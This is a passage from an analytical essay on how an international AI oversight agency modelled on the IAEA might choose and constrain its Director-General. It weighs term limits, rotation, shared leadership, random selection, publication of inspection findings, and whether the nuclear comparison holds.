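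Real governments would be less loyal than these invented ones, as the IAEA's 2009 ballots showed. A's camp has two more votes than it needs to block a candidate under the two-thirds rule, so it would lose that power if three governments deserted it.

The vote count would also change if the main division were between AI producers and the rest. Suppose only eight of the 35 members build advanced AI, some from each camp. The other 27 could elect a head over the producers' objections, even if the rules required a two-thirds majority of 24. The producers would probably refuse to join on those terms. The IAEA deals with a similar problem by reserving enough Board seats for states advanced in nuclear technology that they can block a candidate.

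### Remedies and their costs

Limiting the head to a single term would matter most in an agency where one power could block a second term. Under the MIRI draft, a Director-General who wanted to stay would have to satisfy both Washington and Beijing for four years and might hesitate to report either of them. A single six-year term would remove this pressure. But governments would lose the gentlest way to remove a poor head, which is to decline to reappoint them, and they would fight harder over each appointment because it would last longer. AI also changes quickly, so someone chosen for expertise in one kind of system might end up supervising another before the six years were over.

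A single-term head might court the next employer instead, so an agency could also ban him or her from seeking other office. An AI company could offer a retiring head far more money than any government, so the ban would need to cover the companies under inspection as well as diplomatic posts like the one Grossi is seeking at the UN, and last several years after the term ended. This would discourage good candidates, especially mid-career engineers, unless the agency paid them during the wait. The ban would also be hard to enforce against someone who had already left.

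Governments could take turns filling the post, as Tunisia suggested for the IAEA in 1961. In the invented council, the two powers' camps and the unaligned might each choose the head for one term in three. Each power would spend two terms in three under a head chosen by others, and it could delay a difficult investigation until its own turn came. Each group would also still have to agree on a candidate, which the developing countries failed to do at the IAEA in 1981, so rotation might only replace the contest between groups with a smaller one within each group.

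Another old idea is shared leadership, which the Soviet Union promoted as the "troika" in 1961. It is better suited to giving permission than to making accusations. The MIRI draft uses a form of it at training sites, where the American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run. If they disagree, the run does not start, which is acceptable under a treaty against dangerous training. But if two joint heads disagreed about whether a country had cheated, the agency would report nothing, which would benefit a country that had.

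The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, relies partly on chance to fill its leading positions. Ten randomly selected contributors serve for a year on the committee that makes the appointments, according to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026). Governments cannot easily lobby a committee before they know who is on it. However, a draw can produce a lopsided result. If the invented council drew ten of its 35 members at random, A's camp would have a majority about once in eight draws, and B's less than once in a hundred. B would be unlikely to accept those odds. The IETF has also faced complaints that companies gain influence by paying their employees to take part as individuals.

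Governments want to control the head because the head can soften or exaggerate what inspectors find. Publishing what inspectors measured and how certain they were would make that harder. But the evidence might include a company's code or reveal how to make a dangerous model. The agency could publish a summary and let every council member read the full version, though leaks would become more likely with more readers. Some findings would have to remain secret, and the head's judgement would still matter for those. Even so, publication would be a more direct way than a new term limit or a rota to reduce the value of controlling the post.

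An agency that sets technical limits quickly would also need an automatic interim head. Under Article III of the MIRI draft, only the Director-General can make urgent changes to the limits, so a deadlock over the appointment could leave nobody able to do so. The treaty could name the most senior deputy as interim head and bar that person from standing for the permanent post, which would avoid the conflict of interest that Feruta faced in 2019. Governments would compete over the deputy's post instead, and a power that liked the deputy might deliberately prolong a deadlock. An interim head would still be safer than a vacancy, but the treaty should limit the interim term and perhaps require a different deputy to take over after six months.

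### Does the comparison with the IAEA mislead?

The IAEA's authority depends on physical evidence. Its inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent, and that an "IAEA for AI" that ignored this difference would copy the institution "without its epistemic foundation". On this view, the IAEA's experience is a poor guide to an agency whose inspectors could not establish what they were looking at.

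The usual reply is that inspectors can count chips and computation even if they cannot measure intelligence. The MIRI draft requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. This works as long as dangerous systems need large numbers of chips. The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms or a new approach to AI could reduce the number needed.

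The IAEA has always relied on more than physical evidence. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* points out that it needed help from intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to detect secret nuclear work in Iraq and Iran. The arguments over Amano's reports were fiercest where his staff had to judge documents supplied by governments. An AI agency would have to make more judgements of that kind. If its evidence were less certain than the IAEA's, the head's personal judgement would matter more, and governments would have a stronger reason to fight over the post.

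According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, critics also argue that AI develops too quickly for an international agency and that governments do not share a fear of it like the one that followed Hiroshima. The first point is serious, because the IAEA's elections can take months and its 2025 finding against Iran came years after the violations. An AI agency would need faster procedures. The second point overstates how united governments were about nuclear energy. The IAEA began work twelve years after Hiroshima, and within another four years the Soviet Union was boycotting its Director General.

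The same review mentions that several overlapping bodies might govern AI without a central agency, a possibility that is harder to answer. WAICO and the American–Chinese dialogue already fit this description. The United States and the Soviet Union fought over the IAEA's leadership in 1961 because both were members and neither had another agency to turn to. If China leads one AI organisation and the United States works through others, the rivals will compete for members first. Countries like the twelve in the invented council would then have to decide which to join, and some might join both if neither power made them choose.
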